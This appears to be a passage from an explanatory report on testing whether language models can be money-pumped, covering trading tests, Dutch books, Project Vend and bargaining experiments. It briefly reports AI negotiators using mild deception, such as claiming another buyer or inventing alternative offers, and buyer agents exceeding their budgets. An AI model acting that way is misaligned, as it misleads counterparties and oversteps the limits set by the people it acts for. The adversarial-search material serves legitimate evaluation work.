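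The order of the options matters too. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical investments, some models almost always picked the same label. They removed this bias from their estimates by presenting each menu twice with the labels swapped. However, averaging over both orders makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, so a tester should report the two orders separately. The bias made no financial difference when the investments were identical, but a counterparty that chooses the order of its offers could use it to get a nearly indifferent model to accept a slightly worse deal.

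### Trading for money

In a trading test, the tester gives the model some money and a ticket, lists every offer that will follow, and explains what will happen if the model refuses them all. The model then answers each offer in turn. For each possible outcome, the tester compares what the model ends up with to what it would have had if it had refused every offer.

The model knows the offers in advance and can use foresight, so the test should include pumps like those Gustafsson describes for agents with foresight, such as the $3 charge for cancelling a later swap. It should also include some good trades, because otherwise a model that refuses everything will get a perfect score. Even then, the test covers only the pumps the tester thought of.

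A model can also lose money because it loses track of its balance. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins even though the researchers had told it that it had plenty left. Restating the balance before each offer and asking the model to work out what each choice would leave it with helps to distinguish losses caused by such mistakes from losses caused by the model's decision rule.

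Most published studies calculate what a trader could win without carrying out the trades. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chadwick and colleagues that constructed money pumps from models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their inconsistent probabilities. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) counted cycles in models' rankings of cards from the game Dominion, then asked the models whether they wanted to remove the cycles. Neither method would detect an agent that chooses between gambles by their median outcome.

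Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistent probabilities on a large scale. They asked 15 models how likely a stock's next return was to fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee at those odds. In one case, a model gave two separate ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. A bettor could buy bets on the two ranges and sell a bet on the combined range, for a sure profit of about 3 cents if each bet paid $1.

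The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the total stake against GPT-OSS-120B to 20% against Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random variation was not the main cause of its inconsistency. But its answers did depend on the wording. Its inconsistency increased when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much more when they said their gut feeling was 70%. The inconsistency almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 ranges in a single prompt.

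*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a more direct check on wording, which asks for the probability of the same event under two descriptions. If the answers differ, a bettor can buy a bet on the event at the lower price and sell it at the higher one. Raising the stakes can make the profit as large as the bettor likes, so testers should report it as a share of the amount staked, as Andrews and Sarkar do.

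A model can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose it says today that the chance of rain is 60%, but its forecasts after tomorrow's barometer reading will average 50%, by its own estimate of what the reading will be. A bookmaker can exploit this in three trades:

1. Today, the bookmaker sells the model a $1 bet on rain for 60 cents.
2. Also today, the bookmaker pays the model 50 cents for a promise to hand over tomorrow's price of that bet.
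3. Tomorrow, the bookmaker collects on the promise and uses the money to buy back the bet.

The bookmaker keeps 10 cents whatever the barometer shows. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) proves that, if the two forecasts differ by D, a bookmaker who repeats the bets at the largest stake the model can afford takes D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth, or about 9% here.

All these bets exploit inconsistent beliefs. They would also work against an expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs, and a median chooser with consistent probabilities would pass the checks. So the bets reveal a weakness in many models but don't show how those models rank gambles.

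Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell small items, such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for them. People usually ask more as sellers than they would pay as buyers, but the model did the opposite, asking for $5.17 on average and offering $7.89. If it stood by those prices, a trader could buy an item from it and sell it back for a profit of $2.72, with no gamble involved. Describing the item as an unexpected gift that someone wanted to buy changed the selling price, but didn't bring it up to the buying price.

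### A counterparty that searches

A tester with a copy of the model can act as its counterparty and automate the search for trades on which it loses money. The tester proposes many trades, keeps those that make the copy lose money, changes them slightly and tries again. The tester then repeats the most profitable trades on fresh copies, since some will have worked only by luck. The search doesn't explain why the model lost, and it may miss a money pump, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is safe.

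A counterparty that can write anything will probably find persuasion before it finds a flaw in how the model ranks gambles. In *EvoEmo* (2025), researchers evolved emotional tactics for AI agents that negotiate prices. The process often settled on psychological pressure and mild deception, such as a seller claiming to have another interested buyer, because these were easier to find than more honest strategies.

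Such messages can also change how a model handles risk. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it almost stopped gambling. When they told it to act angry, it took more gambles, including some that were worth less on average than the sure amount. A tester who saw only these choices might conclude that the model normally follows a decision rule it had adopted only for that conversation.

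To control for gullibility, the tester can let the counterparty change only the prices, prizes and probabilities in a fixed template. If the counterparty also sends messages, the tester can repeat the winning trades without the messages and check whether the agent still loses. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes an adversary that learns to bet against a model's probabilities. Bets leave little room for persuasion, but this kind of adversary again looks for inconsistent beliefs. To find median choosers, the tester would have to offer gambles with a chance of winning close to one half.

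### Shops, markets and bargaining

The clearest real losses so far came from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran an automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The store lost money over time. According to the project's December 2025 update, mischievous employees goaded the model into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

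The employees exploited the model running the shop in the everyday sense, through persuasion and its poor business judgement. This had nothing to do with medians, because the model wasn't choosing between gambles when it sold a cube below cost. Any sensible way of ranking gambles would reject a certain loss with nothing in return. Newer models and better tools later made the shop profitable, but people could still manipulate it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

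Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The agents search for each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete purchases. The researchers used it to measure how much the agents gained from trading and how vulnerable they were to manipulation and bias. The experiment was not designed to identify the rule an agent uses to rank gambles, and poor purchases could come from a bad search or a misleading message.

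Bargaining experiments have found models that give away too much. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some agents what the other side cared about. The agents took this in early but often failed to use it, and the final deals depended heavily on opening offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini sometimes made large concessions at the wrong moment, and that another OpenAI model invented alternative offers to strengthen its position. Weak strategy hurt these agents mostly by reducing their share of the gains from trade.

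A buyer that pays more than its budget has clearly made a mistake. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a seller that begged for a better price. Before training on negotiation, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters exceeded its budget in 7.8% of negotiations. After training, it did so in only 0.2%, and it kept about 70% of the available gains in the deals it made. Since training on bargaining alone removed most of the overspending, the cause was probably error or pressure from the seller.

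### A test for median choice

A test that could settle the question would start by asking the model how much it would pay for a chance of winning $100, as the chance rises from 5% to 95% in small steps. An agent that maximises the mean will pay steadily more as the chance rises. One that maximises the median will pay nothing until the chance passes 50%, then almost $100. For an agent that maximises the 30% quantile, the same jump comes at 70%, so the tester can work out the quantile from where the jump occurs.

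As a second check, Andrews proposes asking models to divide a budget between payouts that depend on which event happens, then using a theorem by Echenique and Saito that identifies which patterns of choice fit expected utility. Suppose three events are equally likely, and a $1 payout costs 32 cents on the first event, 33 cents on the second and 35 cents on the third. With $65 to spend, an agent that maximises its median payout buys $100 on each of the two cheaper events and nothing on the third. An agent that maximises its mean payout spends everything on the cheapest event, while a very risk-averse agent buys about $65 on each.

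If the model could still be a median chooser, the tester next offers trades involving the $10 draw, where a failed draw leaves the model with either ticket A (a sure $1) or ticket B (a 40% chance of $10). In one version, the model starts with A and can pay 10 cents to swap it for B before the draw, then another 10 cents to swap back if the draw fails. In the other, it starts with B and can pay $3 to prevent a later offer to exchange B for A. The tester announces all the offers at the start.

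| How the model chooses | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises average money | Buys B and keeps it | Pays nothing and keeps B |
| Maximises expected utility but is risk-averse enough to prefer A | Keeps A | Pays nothing and later takes A |
| Median, treating each offer as the last | Buys B, then pays to swap back | Pays nothing and later takes A |
| Median, with foresight | Keeps A | Pays $3 |
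| Median, keeping to its opening plan | Buys B and keeps it | Pays nothing and keeps B |

Only the median choosers in the third and fourth rows suffer a sure loss. The median chooser that keeps to its opening plan behaves like the mean maximiser, so a test using only these trades would not distinguish them.

Reducing the chance of winning the draw from 40% to 10% solves this problem and provides a control. Ticket B would then give the model only a 46% chance of $10 overall, so every median chooser would prefer A both before and after the draw. The median choosers would stop losing money, and the one with a fixed plan would keep A, while the mean maximiser would still buy B. Only one number in the wording of the offers changes. If a model still pays $3 after the change, its losses must have some other cause, such as gullibility or a habit of accepting offers.

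The tester should run each version at least 100 times, with the options in both orders and in several wordings. With 100 runs, a 20-percentage-point difference in how often the model pays is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should also run the trades on a model known to choose by the median, to check that the test can detect one. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt chosen levels of risk aversion, and similar training might produce a median chooser. Offering that model many of the $1 bets with a 1% risk at once would then show whether it judges them together.

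Existing results suggest that models which reason before answering would mostly pass, because they tend to maximise average money when nobody gives them another goal. But users do give them other goals. A user might ask an agent to do whatever will probably leave the user better off. An agent that took this literally would sell a 49% chance of $1,000 for a dollar, because the user would probably win nothing by keeping it. The tester should therefore repeat the trades with instructions like that one.
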